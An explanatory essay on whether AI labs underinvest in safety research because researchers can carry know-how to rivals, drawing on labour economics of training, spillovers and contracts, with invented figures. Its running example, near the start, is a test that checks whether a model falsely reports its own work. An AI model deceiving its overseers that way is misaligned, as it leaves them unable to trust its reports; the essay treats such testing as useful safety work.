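# Do AI labs spend too little on safety research because their researchers can take it to rivals?

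## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also pay for safety research, which is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, as distinct from work meant to make them more capable. Safety researchers learn things that competing labs would find useful, and they can change employers. Economists have asked since at least the 1960s whether a firm spends less on training and research when its staff can take the results to a competitor. The question here is whether AI labs spend too little on safety research for that reason.

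Suppose a lab pays a researcher for two years to develop a way of testing models for deception. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as influence that works by systematically creating false beliefs in others for the sake of some goal. A test might give a model a task that it cannot finish honestly, then compare the model's account of its work with a log of what it did. Besides the researcher's salary, the project takes up senior colleagues' time and computing time that the lab could have sold. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats safety research, capability research and serving paying customers as three competing uses of the same chips. The method works, but the researcher then takes a job at a rival lab. A few months later, the rival is running deception tests that it would otherwise have needed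 much longer to build.

Gan notes that safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart and that genuine safety work can advance capability. The deception test is close to the border between them, since a model that reports its own work accurately is safer and a business will also pay more for it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, divides safety work by whether the market rewards it. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a lab that fixes this gains business. Work against rare catastrophes brings no such reliable advantage, however much it matters. A lab may therefore lose customers when a rival learns to stop its chatbot inventing facts, but it may lose none when a rival learns to prevent a rare catastrophe.

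### What leaves with the researcher

Some of what the researcher learned is in files: the code, the test scenarios and the write-up of results. Safety know-how means everything people learn by doing safety research, including what nobody has written down. Li, Wang and colleagues built software that tries to reproduce machine-learning experiments from published papers. Their paper, *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), sorts this unwritten knowledge into three types, following the sociologist Harry Collins.

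Relational knowledge is what authors leave out because they assume their readers already have it. In the deception project, it might be which older test suite the team borrowed its scenarios from. Somatic knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words. After reading thousands of transcripts, the researcher can often tell whether a model is hiding something or has misread the question. Collective knowledge consists of working habits that a whole community shares but no single member could fully explain, such as the usual tricks for getting a training run to work.

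A determined outsider can recover much of this knowledge. In Li and colleagues' scheme, an outsider can recover relational knowledge by carefully reading related papers and their code, somatic knowledge by running the experiment and watching what goes wrong, and collective knowledge by comparing many similar projects. So the rival in the example could have built its own deception tests. Hiring saved it time and the computing power it would have used on failed attempts, and gave it a person who already knew which approaches didn't work. Economists call this "learning by hiring", and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies.

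Know-how can also reach a rival without anyone changing jobs, for example when the lab publishes its deception test or the rival imitates the lab's released product. One way to imitate a product is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to copy the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A paper contains only what its authors wrote down and the lab chose to publish. Distillation can reproduce some of the finished model's behaviour, perhaps including its honesty, but it reveals little about the tests the lab ran during development. A lab may also spend too little on safety research because rivals can copy its products, but that is a separate problem, which keeping its researchers from leaving would not solve.

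### Training, contracts and secrets

The standard terms for what employees learn at work, general and specific training, come from the economist Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1964). General training raises a worker's productivity as much at other employers as at the one that provides it. Becker's example is a machinist who learns the trade in the army and is then just as useful to a steel or aircraft firm. Specific training raises productivity only at the employer that provides it. Becker called this strict case "completely specific" and used "specific" for any training that raises productivity more at the firm providing it than elsewhere. At an AI lab, learning to write a deception test that a model will not recognise as a test is general training, while learning which internal tool launches the tests, or whom to ask for more computing time, is specific. Most jobs teach some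 of each, and Becker treated the mix as the sum of a general part and a specific part.

A spillover is a benefit from one firm's research that reaches others who did not pay for it. The rival's better deception tests are a spillover from the first lab's two years of spending.

Labs have a few legal means of slowing that spillover. A non-compete clause is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set period. Under a one-year clause, the researcher could resign at any time but could not start at the rival until a year had passed, by which point newer models might have made the tests out of date. The clause's usefulness to the lab depends on its enforceability, meaning how readily the courts of a state or country will uphold it. Trout points out that such clauses are void in California, where much of the industry's workforce is. Garden leave is a paid period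 after resignation during which the employee may not start work elsewhere. For example, the lab might pay the researcher a full salary for three months to stay at home.

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company takes care to keep confidential, and the company can sue someone who steals it. The lab's bank of test scenarios and its records of which unreleased models failed them could qualify. Trade secret law does not protect an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, so it could not cover the researcher's sense of what makes a scenario convincing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives this limit as one reason why workers take know-how with them when they change jobs.

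### The argument, step by step

With these terms in hand, the case for thinking that departures hold back safety research runs as follows.

1. Safety research creates know-how that lives in people and is useful at rival labs.
2. Those people can leave for rivals, and do.
3. Neither the researcher nor the hiring lab pays the first lab for the know-how that leaves.
4. The rival's gain costs the first lab more than it helps it.

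Conclusion A: the mobility of researchers lowers what labs spend on safety research.

5. The fall in spending removes more know-how than the movement of researchers spreads.

Conclusion B: less safety know-how ends up in use than if researchers stayed where they were.

Premise 1 would fail if the know-how were all in files, which the lab could lock up, or if it were all specific to one lab, since rivals would then have no reason to want it. In the second case, the lab could still lose money when a researcher left. Becker observed that a firm that has paid for specific training loses part of its outlay when the worker quits, even if no competitor gains. This is an ordinary cost of staff turnover, and the lab would bear it wherever the researcher went.

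Part of the effect in premise 2 comes from researchers being able to leave, even if they stay. A researcher with an offer from a rival can show it to a manager and ask for a raise. If the lab matches the offer, it keeps the know-how but has paid for it twice, once while the researcher was learning and again to keep the researcher. Mobility could therefore make safety research less worthwhile even for a lab with very few departures.

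Premise 3 is open to dispute, since either the researcher or the rival might pay the first lab. The researcher might have paid by accepting a lower salary while learning, which is how Becker thought workers in a competitive labour market pay for general training. Or the rival might buy the know-how from the lab that produced it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave a reason to expect few such sales. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until it has the information, and by then it has no need to pay.

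It also matters whether a departing researcher takes a skill or a discovery to the rival. Becker argued that the two differ in who owns them. Nobody can use a worker's skill without their consent, so the worker can charge for it and has a reason to invest in it, whereas any firm can use an innovation that no patent or secrecy protects. The deception researcher takes both a skill in spotting deception and a method that the rival's existing staff can soon run. Becker's reasoning fits the skill much better than the method.

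Premise 4 holds if the first lab loses more than it gains. It may lose customers, or its lead, to a rival whose models are now more trustworthy. It may also gain, because better tests make an accident at the rival less likely, and such an accident could reduce public trust in every lab or lead to tighter regulation of them all.

Even if all four premises are true, they establish conclusion A but not conclusion B. Arrow described the tension that separates the two. Passing on existing information costs very little, so the best use of it is to let everyone have it free. But if everyone can have it free, no firm has a reason to pay for producing it. He named the movement of staff between firms as one of the ways information spreads, so departures weaken the reason to do the research but also put the finished research to wider use.

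When researchers can move between labs, each lab may end up using more or less safety know-how, as an invented example shows. Suppose two labs would each run ten safety projects, all different, if researchers could never leave. Each lab would then use the know-how from ten projects. If researchers can move, suppose half of each lab's know-how reaches the other. If each lab cuts back to eight projects, it has the know-how from its own eight plus the equivalent of four from its rival, or twelve in total. Spending has fallen but more know-how is in use, so conclusion A is true and conclusion B is false. If each lab instead cuts back to six projects, it has six plus three, or nine, which is fewer than the original ten, so both conclusions are true.

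More generally, if a share *s* of each lab's know-how reaches the other, premise 5 is true only when spending falls by more than *s*/(1 + *s*). If half of it reaches the other, spending must fall by more than a third. The formula assumes that know-how is proportional to spending and that the labs' projects do not overlap. If both labs would have run the same projects, a departing researcher brings the rival nothing new, and any cut in spending is a net loss.

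### Too little by which measure

Conclusion A compares safety spending with and without mobility. Lower spending is not necessarily too low, so a claim of underinvestment needs a benchmark. One benchmark is the amount that is best for the individual lab, given that its staff can leave. A second is the amount that is best for all the labs together, which is what a single owner of them all would choose, because that owner would count a dollar gained by a rival the same as a dollar lost by the first lab. A third is the amount that is best for society, which also takes into account everyone outside the labs whom an AI accident would hurt.

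The figures for the deception project are again invented. The project costs $10 million and is worth $12 million to the first lab if the researcher stays. If the researcher leaves, it is worth $8 million to the first lab, which has lost some of its advantage, and $5 million to the rival. The public gains $20 million from the project.

A lab that expects the researcher to leave would spend $10 million to get back $8 million, so refusing the project is in its own interest. But the refusal is a mistake for the two labs jointly, because the project would return $13 million to them together. That is $1 million more than it would return if the researcher stayed, so the move that makes the project more valuable to the labs as a group also removes the first lab's reason to fund it. If the project cost $15 million, the labs would be right to refuse it even jointly, though it would still be worth doing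 for society.

The joint benchmark does not always call for more spending than labs choose alone. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin modelled two firms that compete for the same customers. According to their later correction, when spillovers are large enough, firms that cooperate on research but still compete on sales spend more on research than firms acting alone, and come closest to what is best for society. When spillovers are small, firms that don't cooperate at all spend more. Part of each firm's spending goes to winning business from the other, which would not benefit a single owner of both. So if little know-how leaves with researchers, labs could be spending more on safety than their joint interest would justify, at least on the kind of safety that wins customers.

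Bengio and colleagues observe that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little reason to invest in preventing them. This would be true even of a lab whose researchers never left. So evidence that labs spend less on safety than society would want does not by itself show that departing researchers are the cause.

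## Who pays for training that is useful everywhere

According to premise 3, neither the researcher nor the hiring lab pays the first lab for the know-how the researcher takes with them. Economists have argued for sixty years over whether workers pay for their general training. Becker concluded that they pay for all of it, in which case a lab loses nothing when they leave. Later economists found firms that were clearly paying for general training, and asked what kind of labour market would make that sensible.

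### When the researcher pays

Take a new researcher whose work would be worth $200,000 a year to any lab without further training. In the first year the lab teaches the researcher to write deception tests. This costs $145,000, which covers a senior colleague's hours, computing time and the work that the researcher does not get done while learning. In the second year the researcher's work is worth $150,000 more, or $350,000, at any lab. (The figures are invented and ignore interest.)

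Suppose the first lab offers $300,000 for the second year. A rival could offer $320,000 and still make $30,000 on the hire, another could offer $330,000, and so on until the salary reaches $350,000. The first lab has to match that to keep the researcher, so it makes no profit in the second year and can't recover its $145,000. Knowing this, it will provide the training only if the researcher pays for it by working the first year for $55,000 instead of $200,000. The researcher has reason to agree, because the two years bring in $405,000 with the training and $400,000 without it.

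Becker described the firm's position in the training period as MP′ + G = W + C. MP′ is what the trainee could have produced without stopping to learn, W is the trainee's wage, and C is the full cost of the training. G is the firm's return, the discounted total by which the worker's output exceeds their wage in later periods. When the training is perfectly general, competition raises the later wage by as much as the later output, so G is zero and the equation becomes W = MP′ − C. The trainee therefore bears the full cost through a lower wage.

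In a market like this, the lab makes no profit on a trained researcher who stays, so it loses none when one leaves. The researcher receives the entire gain from the training, and so has reason to buy it whenever it is worth its cost. Premise 3 would then be false, and mobility would not reduce training.

Becker cited the American military as an employer that ignored this logic. It paid for much of its recruits' training, then paid skilled staff less than civilian employers did. People enlisted readily for the skilled jobs and left once trained. Becker noted that well over 90 per cent of US commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. The forces could carry on because nobody judged them by profits. A lab that paid for general training and then paid less than the market rate would likewise be training researchers for the rest of the industry, at its shareholders'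 expense.

Becker's result depends on the researcher being able to afford lower pay during training. Some may be unable to live on $55,000, and banks rarely lend against future skill. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, showed that if rivals still bid the wage up to full productivity, the employer won't fund the training either, because it would recover nothing, and the worker goes untrained. The researcher also has to trust the lab, which might assign a year of routine work after the researcher has accepted low pay in return for training.

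### When the employer pays

Many firms pay for training that their workers could use at other firms. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke 1999) assembles the evidence, and its most detailed case is the German apprenticeship. German firms teach apprentices a prescribed curriculum and outside examiners test them at the end, so most of what they learn is useful throughout the trade. A 1991 survey by Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Training put the gross cost of an apprentice at about 29,600 marks a year and the value of the apprentice's work at about 11,700, which left the firm with a net cost of roughly 18,000 marks.

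That estimate includes the cost of part-time trainers whom the firm would have employed anyway. It also values apprentices' work by the wages of skilled workers, who may produce more than they earn. So Acemoglu and Pischke left out the part-time trainers and doubled the value of the apprentices' work. On those assumptions the average firm made a net gain, but firms with 500 or more employees still lost about 7,500 marks a year on each apprentice. Small firms may therefore be using apprentices as cheap labour, but the large firms' losses are hard to explain with Becker's theory.

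The same survey article covers American temporary-help agencies, which teach typing and computer skills to people who may never work for them. The agencies don't pay wages during training, but they cover all the other costs. Acemoglu and Pischke also gave two examples that fit Becker's theory well. Trainee securities brokers earn close to the minimum wage until they get their professional certificate, and some economists take junior posts at Harvard when other departments would pay more.

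Their explanation of why some firms do pay begins with the cost of changing jobs. Suppose changing jobs would cost our researcher $50,000, with or without training. The lab can then pay the researcher $50,000 less than their work is worth without losing them. It pays $150,000 for work worth $200,000 before training, and $300,000 for work worth $350,000 after. It makes $50,000 either way, so it still has no reason to pay for training.

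Now suppose that moving costs an untrained researcher $50,000 and a trained one $110,000. Training now raises the wage by $90,000, from $150,000 to $240,000, and raises output by $150,000. The lab's yearly profit on the researcher rises from $50,000 to $110,000, so the lab itself would pay up to $60,000 for the training if it were sure that the researcher would stay. Economists use the term wage compression for cases like this, where training raises a worker's productivity by more than it raises the wage that rivals will pay.

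In Acemoglu and Pischke's notation, a worker with an amount τ of training produces f(τ) and could earn v(τ) elsewhere. The firm's expected profit from training is (1 − β)(1 − q)[f(τ) − v(τ)] − c(τ), where c(τ) is the cost of training, q is the chance that the worker and firm part, and β is the worker's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. The firm will pay for some training only if f rises faster than v, because a constant gap between them, however large, earns it no more from trained workers than from untrained ones. Mobility matters here, though it did not for Becker, because as q rises the firm is less likely to collect its profit and so trains less.

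Acemoglu and Pischke gave several reasons why the gap might widen. One is the cost of searching for a new job. A worker who quits may be unemployed for a time and must then bargain with a new employer, which keeps part of what the worker produces. Skilled workers produce more, so they lose more by quitting.

Rivals may also be unable to judge a worker's ability. The current employer has watched the person work, and rivals suspect that it did not try hard to keep the people who leave. In Acemoglu and Pischke's model, training multiplies ability, so it adds little to weak workers' output, and rivals who expect mostly weak workers raise their offers only slightly for trained ones. This gives the firm a reason to pay for training. If training instead added the same amount to everyone's output, rivals would raise their offers by that full amount, and the firm would again have no reason to pay.

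Acemoglu and Pischke used the German army draft to test whether employers knew things about their apprentices that rivals did not. They compared apprentices who left their firm because they were drafted with those who stayed and those who quit for other reasons. The drafted apprentices later earned more than either group. Every employer could see that the draft had made them leave, so leaving didn't raise doubts about their skill. This is good evidence that German employers did know more than rivals, but it doesn't show how much of the firms' spending on training that advantage explains.

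Finally, some general skills are worth more when combined with skills or equipment that only one firm has. If a lab's internal tools make a good deception researcher twice as fast, part of that skill's value exists only at that lab. Here too, the tools have to help skilled researchers more than less skilled ones. If they saved every researcher the same number of hours, they would raise profit without giving the lab any reason to train.

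Comparisons between countries weakly support the same conclusion. About 72 per cent of young German workers received formal training, against about 10 per cent of Americans in their first seven years of work. After ten years in the labour market, the typical American man had held six jobs, compared with one or two for the typical German. Acemoglu and Pischke warned that the training figures came from surveys with different methods, and another American survey gave 17 per cent. Germany and the United States also differ in their unions, examinations and wage floors, any of which could explain some of the gap.

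### What the next employer gains for nothing

Wage compression gives the lab a reason to train, but it also lets some of the gain go to a third party. In the earlier example, training a researcher costs $145,000, adds $150,000 to their productivity at any employer, and raises their outside wage by $90,000. Here we also assume that the researcher has a 0.8 chance of staying, in which case the lab pays them only what rivals would offer.

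The researcher gains $90,000 whether they stay or leave, and whoever employs them gains the other $60,000. With an 80% chance that the researcher stays, the lab expects to gain $48,000 and the unknown future employer $12,000. The future employer has no part in the decision about the training, so the researcher and the lab will together pay at most $138,000. The training costs $145,000, so it does not happen, although it would have produced $150,000, or $5,000 more than it cost.

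Acemoglu (1997), in *Training and Innovation in an Imperfect Labour Market*, identified this loss. The loss occurs only with both wage compression and turnover, as the same example shows when the outside wage rises by different amounts. In every row, the training still adds $150,000 and the researcher stays with probability 0.8.

| Rise in outside wage | Researcher gains | Lab expects | Future employer expects | Most that researcher and lab will pay |
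|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $0 | $150,000 |
| $120,000 | $120,000 | $24,000 | $6,000 | $144,000 |
| $90,000 | $90,000 | $48,000 | $12,000 | $138,000 |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | $96,000 | $24,000 | $126,000 |

The top row shows Becker's market. In lower rows, the lab is willing to pay more for training, but the lab and researcher together are willing to pay less. So the fact that a lab pays for training doesn't prove that enough training takes place. In the $90,000 row, the $145,000 training goes ahead only if the researcher's chance of leaving is below one in twelve. A non-compete clause might lower the chance that far, but whether firms train more where courts enforce such clauses is an empirical question.

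The researcher cannot recover the missing $12,000 by bargaining harder. If the researcher could claim half of the lab's $60,000 by staying, the researcher's expected gain would rise to $114,000 and the lab's would fall to $24,000, so the total would still be $138,000. An exit fee paid to the lab would also only move money between the two of them. They need a payment from the future employer, and Acemoglu argued that they cannot arrange one, because nobody knows at the time of training who that employer will be and a court will not enforce a contract against a firm that never signed it. In European football, a player's new club used to pay the old one a transfer fee even if his contract had run out, until a European court ruled against this in the Bosman case in 1995.

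Acemoglu's reason is weaker for frontier labs than for most firms, because the labs can more easily identify who might hire their researchers. A German bakery cannot list everyone who might hire its apprentice, but a lab that trains a deception researcher could name the few likely employers. The labs could in principle agree on terms with one another in advance, and the obstacles are more legal and strategic than practical.

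The same paper also has a more hopeful result. In Acemoglu's model, training is worth more at firms that have adopted a new technology, and the technology is worth more to firms that can hire trained people. Firms may therefore adopt the technology and workers train, or neither may happen because each side expects the other to hold back. A researcher deciding whether to specialise in deception tests faces a similar choice. The skill is a poor investment if only one lab runs such tests and a much better one if five do, so each lab that starts a testing programme makes researchers elsewhere more willing to learn the skill.

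### Whether poaching distorts training

Many economists and governments have concluded that there is too little training because firms hire trained staff from one another. Stevens (1994), in *A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition*, gave this idea a formal basis. She studied skills that other firms can use but few compete for, perhaps because only a few firms have any use for them. Stevens (1999), in *Should Firms be Required to Pay for Vocational Training?*, calls these skills "transferable" to distinguish them from Becker's general skills, whose price a competitive market sets.

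In Stevens's 1994 model, the shortfall in training is worst when competition for skilled workers is moderate. The example above suggests why. When labs compete fiercely for a researcher, the outside wage rises by nearly the full $150,000, so a future employer gains little. When they hardly compete, the researcher rarely moves. The loss is the chance of leaving multiplied by the gap between productivity and wage, so it is largest when both are substantial. The deception researcher's skill looks transferable in Stevens's sense, since the most demanding part of the work needs a frontier model to test and few companies have one. But those few companies bid hard, and how hard they bid determines whether the market is near the middle of her range or near Becker's fully competitive end.

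Stevens found a second effect that could matter as much for safety. Firms spend too much on training that is useful only to them, because staff with such skills have less reason to leave. A lab worried about departures might build its safety work around private tools and methods that are useless elsewhere. Its safety budget could then stay the same while a smaller share of the resulting know-how was useful to other labs.

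Moen and Rosén (2004), in *Does Poaching Distort Training?*, found that firms provide the right amount of training, whereas Acemoglu had found too little. In their model, some firms are better at training people and others are better at using trained people, so it is useful for workers to change jobs. Firms advertise their wages, and workers with different levels of training look for work in separate markets. Moen and Rosén's 2002 working paper explained why the results differ. In Acemoglu's model, trained and untrained workers search in one pool, where the untrained get in the way of the trained and reduce the return on training.

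Acemoglu treats the future employer's $12,000 as a windfall. In Moen and Rosén's model, it pays for recruitment, because new firms keep opening vacancies for trained workers until the profit on a hire only just covers the cost of recruiting. In the model, the researcher and the lab therefore share all the net gains from the training, which gives them the right incentive to invest in it.

This holds only if the firm and the worker can act in their joint interest. Moen and Rosén listed ways to do this. The firm can commit in advance to paying experienced staff what they produce, or it can charge people who quit a fee equal to the profit it loses. If it can do neither and pays experienced staff as little as possible, too many of them leave and training tends to be too low. Even then, Moen and Rosén found that subsidizing training would make matters worse, because the amount of training is the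 best available given how often people leave. Using a different model, Lentz and Roys (2023) also found in *Training and Search On the Job* that general training can be efficient however hard it is to change jobs. Like Stevens, they found that firms may provide too much specific training.

Frontier labs meet one of Moen and Rosén's conditions better than the other. Separate markets for trained researchers and newcomers are plausible, because a lab that wants a deception researcher is unlikely to mistake a newcomer for one. Binding pay agreements are less plausible, because a rival's offer can reopen a researcher's pay at any time. Shares that vest over several years partly make up for this. A researcher who leaves early gives up the unvested shares, which works like a quitting fee, and a rival that covers the loss is in effect paying the first lab for the researcher. To that extent, premise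 3 fails on the hiring lab's side as well. However, the payment depends on how many shares are unvested and has no particular relation to what the first lab spent on training.

None of these models has employers competing for customers as well as for staff. Gersbach and Schmutzler (2010), in *Product Markets and Industry-Specific Training*, included both and found that firms will train their workers if other firms do, provided competition for customers is soft enough. Training their own workers lets them avoid paying high wages to hire workers trained elsewhere. Few observers would call competition between frontier labs soft, so this result may not apply to them.

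Employers' complaints do not settle whether poaching leads to too little training. Stevens pointed out that a survey in which firms report cutting back on training for fear of losing people fits a perfectly competitive market just as well. Firms in Becker's market also refuse to pay for general training, but this does no harm because the workers pay for it themselves. A lab manager may therefore be right that poaching makes safety training not worth funding for the lab, but this does not show that anyone is worse off.

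### What safety researchers give up

Becker's model predicts that people learning general skills earn less than they could elsewhere. The best-known test of this among scientists is Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists held at the same time, so that differences in talent would not distort the result. Firms that let their scientists publish offered lower pay.

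A safety researcher who accepts less than a capability team would pay may be paying for training that will raise later earnings, as in Becker's model. The researcher may also accept lower pay for the chance to publish papers, which show rivals what the researcher can do and so push up the outside wage. Or the researcher may care about preventing accidents and prefer the work. In all three cases the lab recovers some of its costs through the lower salary, but the researcher expects to get the money back from a later employer only in the first two. A researcher who cares about preventing accidents is also less likely to leave.

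Pay records for AI researchers as a whole give little sign that those in industry accept lower pay in return for training. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. In 2015 dollars, the pay needed to be in the top 1 per cent rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Researchers who left a university for industry later earned 63 per cent more than comparable researchers who moved between universities. The records don't separate safety researchers from others, and they end before the bidding for researchers that followed ChatGPT's release.

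Researchers paid this much probably capture a large part of the return on what they know, as Becker would expect. Their pay doesn't prove that they capture all of it, because Becker's result concerns how much pay rises when training raises output, and a researcher paid $2 million may produce work worth $5 million. A researcher's pay history doesn't settle the question either. Acemoglu showed that a firm and a worker can share the gains through high pay during training or afterwards, so a researcher whose salary never dips may still have paid for part of the training.

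High pay weakens one objection to Becker, since a researcher on $1 million can afford to give up $145,000 for a year and an apprentice cannot. But a researcher can give up no more than a salary, so no ordinary researcher could take a large enough pay cut to finance a safety project that uses $10 million of computing time. Part of that $10 million buys results that the lab would want even if the researcher learned nothing. Only the rest counts as training, and there is no agreed way to divide it.

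Researchers get much of their training before a lab hires them. Doctoral students in machine learning learn to design experiments, write training code and read the literature, all of which are useful at any AI lab. Students pay for this training by spending years on a stipend, and universities and public research grants pay for most of the rest. Akcigit and colleagues found that average pay for AI researchers in universities was about $87,000 in 2021, though that average includes students and part-time teachers. The gap between that figure and an industry salary is a rough measure of what people give up by learning outside the labs. Charitable donors have largely funded further training through fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors for several months. When a researcher with this background moves to another lab, the first lab loses no investment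 in this earlier training, because others paid for it.

Universities and fellowships cannot easily give researchers practice on unreleased models with large amounts of computing power. Akcigit and colleagues observed that few universities can now afford the infrastructure for frontier research. The question of who pays therefore narrows to the skills that researchers can learn only inside a frontier lab.

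The causes that Acemoglu and Pischke listed apply unevenly to those skills. Search costs should be low, since a safety researcher who wants to move has only a few employers to approach, and they may approach first. A researcher's skill is worth more at a lab than at a university or a charity because the lab has computing power and internal tools that they lack, but other frontier labs have their own. Wages may therefore be compressed between labs and the rest of the world but hardly at all between one lab and another, and premise 3 is about moves between labs.

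The most plausible source of wage compression between labs is that rivals cannot fully see how good a researcher is. They can read a safety researcher's papers, but Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left universities for industry published about 64 per cent fewer papers three years later than those who had moved between universities. Rivals know less about a lab's staff when the lab lets them publish less. *Outplacement, Training, and Recruitment* (Bar-Isaac, Jewitt and Leaver, 2019) models employers who choose how much to reveal about their staff. Where training is valuable and the trainee cannot pay for it up front, the best policy can be to tell rivals everything about people who do not fit the firm and nothing about those who do. Those who fit then earn less than they are worth, which is how they pay for their training. This policy has a serious drawback in safety research,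 because withholding the papers that would show how good a researcher is also keeps the researcher's methods from other labs.

Any pay that a researcher gives up for training buys a skill. In 1983, Ariel Pakes and Shmuel Nitzan asked whether a research employee will also accept lower pay for the chance to leave with a discovery.

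## How hired researchers carry knowledge, and who is paid for it

When the deception researcher leaves, the first lab loses a skilled employee but can still run its deception tests, because information does not wear out with use. It may, however, lose the advantage of being the only lab that has the tests. Arrow doubted that the law could fully protect such an advantage, because a firm that uses information reveals some of it.

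### Paying in advance for the chance to leave

In *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel, Research Employment, and the Establishment of "Rival" Enterprises* (1983), Pakes and Nitzan modelled a firm that hires a scientist knowing that the scientist may later use the results in a competing business. They found that, under the best contract the firm can offer, the risk of departure need not reduce research.

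The hypothetical $10 million deception project shows why. Its results were worth $12 million to the first lab if no rival had them. If a rival had them too, they were worth $8 million to the first lab and $5 million to the rival. Suppose several rivals bid for the researcher until the offer reaches the full $5 million. The first lab would lose $4 million if the researcher left, so it would pay at most that much to keep them. The rival's offer is higher, so the researcher leaves.

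A researcher who expects to collect $5 million at the end of the project will agree at the start to $5 million less in pay. The lab then spends $5 million instead of $10 million and gets results worth $8 million. Its profit is $3 million, compared with $2 million if the researcher could never leave. The lab refused this project in the earlier example but now wants it, because the researcher has in effect paid for the chance to leave by accepting lower pay.

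If the results are instead worth only $3 million to the rival, losing the researcher would still cost the lab $4 million, so the lab will match the rival's $3 million offer and the researcher will stay. The lab can afford this because the researcher accepted $3 million less at the start. Its profit is $2 million, the same as if the researcher could not leave.

Suppose the results are worth M to the lab if it alone has them and D if a rival has them too, and the researcher can get R by taking them away. The researcher leaves only when D + R is greater than M, that is, when leaving raises the joint profit of researcher and lab. The lab's profit is the larger of M and D + R, minus the cost of the project. This is at least M minus the cost, so the researcher's freedom to leave never makes the project less attractive to the lab. With contracts like this, conclusion A would be false.

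Two firms selling the same product to the same customers usually earn less between them than one firm would alone, so a researcher with a valuable discovery will tend to stay unless the rival would use it for different customers. Safety work that customers don't notice is an exception. If the first lab loses no business when a rival learns to prevent a rare catastrophe, any offer from the rival is enough to make leaving worthwhile.

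### Whether labs could use such a contract

The lab and the researcher both need to judge in advance, at least on average, what the researcher will be able to sell. Recent pay offers in AI make that difficult. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025. Few people who joined a lab in 2021 can have accepted lower pay because they expected such offers. Unexpected offers do not reduce the research that came before them, because the lab didn't expect them either. But if the lab now expects huge offers after the next project and the researcher thinks they will go to someone else, the lab will ask for a larger pay cut than the researcher will accept.

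The researcher's salary also limits this contract, as it limits payment for training. Suppose the deception researcher earns $1 million a year. Working on the two-year project for nothing would save the lab $2 million of the $5 million, and the lab would just break even. If the researcher gave up only half the salary, the lab would spend $9 million on results worth $8 million to it, and would turn the project down.

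The problem gets worse when a whole team knows the results. In the case where they are worth $3 million to the rival, suppose any of ten people could deliver them. To keep the results to itself, the lab has to keep all ten, and each can get the same $3 million offer. Matching every offer would cost $30 million to avoid a loss of $4 million, so the lab lets the first person go, and the other nine then have nothing new to sell. The lab and the team end up with $11 million between them instead of $12 million. Even if the ten had given up a total of $3 million in pay beforehand, the lab's profit would be $1 million, half of what it would be if nobody could leave. Frontier safety projects usually involve teams, so this may be the most serious obstacle.

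The contract is also hard to write, because the lab has to promise a payment for staying that depends on what the discovery turns out to be worth, and a court would struggle to measure that. Labs use shares instead, but a lab's share price depends far more on its revenue than on any one safety method. The arrangement doesn't need a non-compete clause, however, since the researcher stays or leaves according to pay.

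Finally, the lab and the researcher have no reason to consider the public when they agree on a contract, even though the public gains $20 million from the deception project in the invented example. When the lab pays the researcher $3 million to stay, both benefit, but the rival's customers go on using models that nobody has tested in this way. A contract that works exactly as Pakes and Nitzan intended can therefore protect spending on safety research while slowing the spread of its results.

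A rival that pays a researcher well has paid for the know-how, but the first lab benefits only if the researcher accepted lower pay there beforehand. Direct payments between companies are rarer, though a 2024 deal came close. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small AI company, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million. Most of that was a fee for licensing Inflection's models, and about $30 million was for agreeing not to sue over the hiring. An employer losing one researcher at a time has much less bargaining power than a company whose founders and staff are leaving together.

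### Evidence from pay

Pakes and Nitzan's theory predicts that people who do research for a firm will start on lower pay than they could get elsewhere and earn more later. Møen (2005) found this pattern in Norway, in *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?* (Jarle Møen is a different economist from the Moen of Moen and Rosén.) Using records that link workers to their employers, he showed that technical staff in firms that do a lot of research earn less early in their careers and more later. He concluded that they pay for at least part of the knowledge they pick up at work, so wages already account for some of what would otherwise be a spillover.

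Becker's theory of general training predicts the same pay pattern, so we can't tell from Møen's result whether the staff were paying for skills or for discoveries. Firms may also defer pay until later in a career for other reasons, such as rewarding effort that is hard to observe. And the evidence concerns ordinary industrial engineers, whose employers were not spending millions of dollars on computing time for each of them. Møen's finding is a good reason to doubt premise 3's requirement that researchers pay nothing, but a lab could recover part of its costs in this way and still find a project unprofitable.

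### Evidence from patents

Premise 1 is that people carry know-how that is useful at rival firms. Much of the evidence comes from patents, which list the earlier patents they build on. If a firm hires an engineer and then starts citing the old employer's patents, some knowledge has probably moved with the engineer.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-hiring*, studied engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. These engineers built on their former employers' ideas more than colleagues who had never worked for those employers. Knowledge was more likely to transfer when the hiring firm relied less on its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core business. Applied to AI, these conditions suggest that a deception researcher would teach more to a lab with little safety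 testing of its own than to one with a large programme. Frontier labs closely resemble one another in most of their technology, but they may differ more in how much safety work they do.

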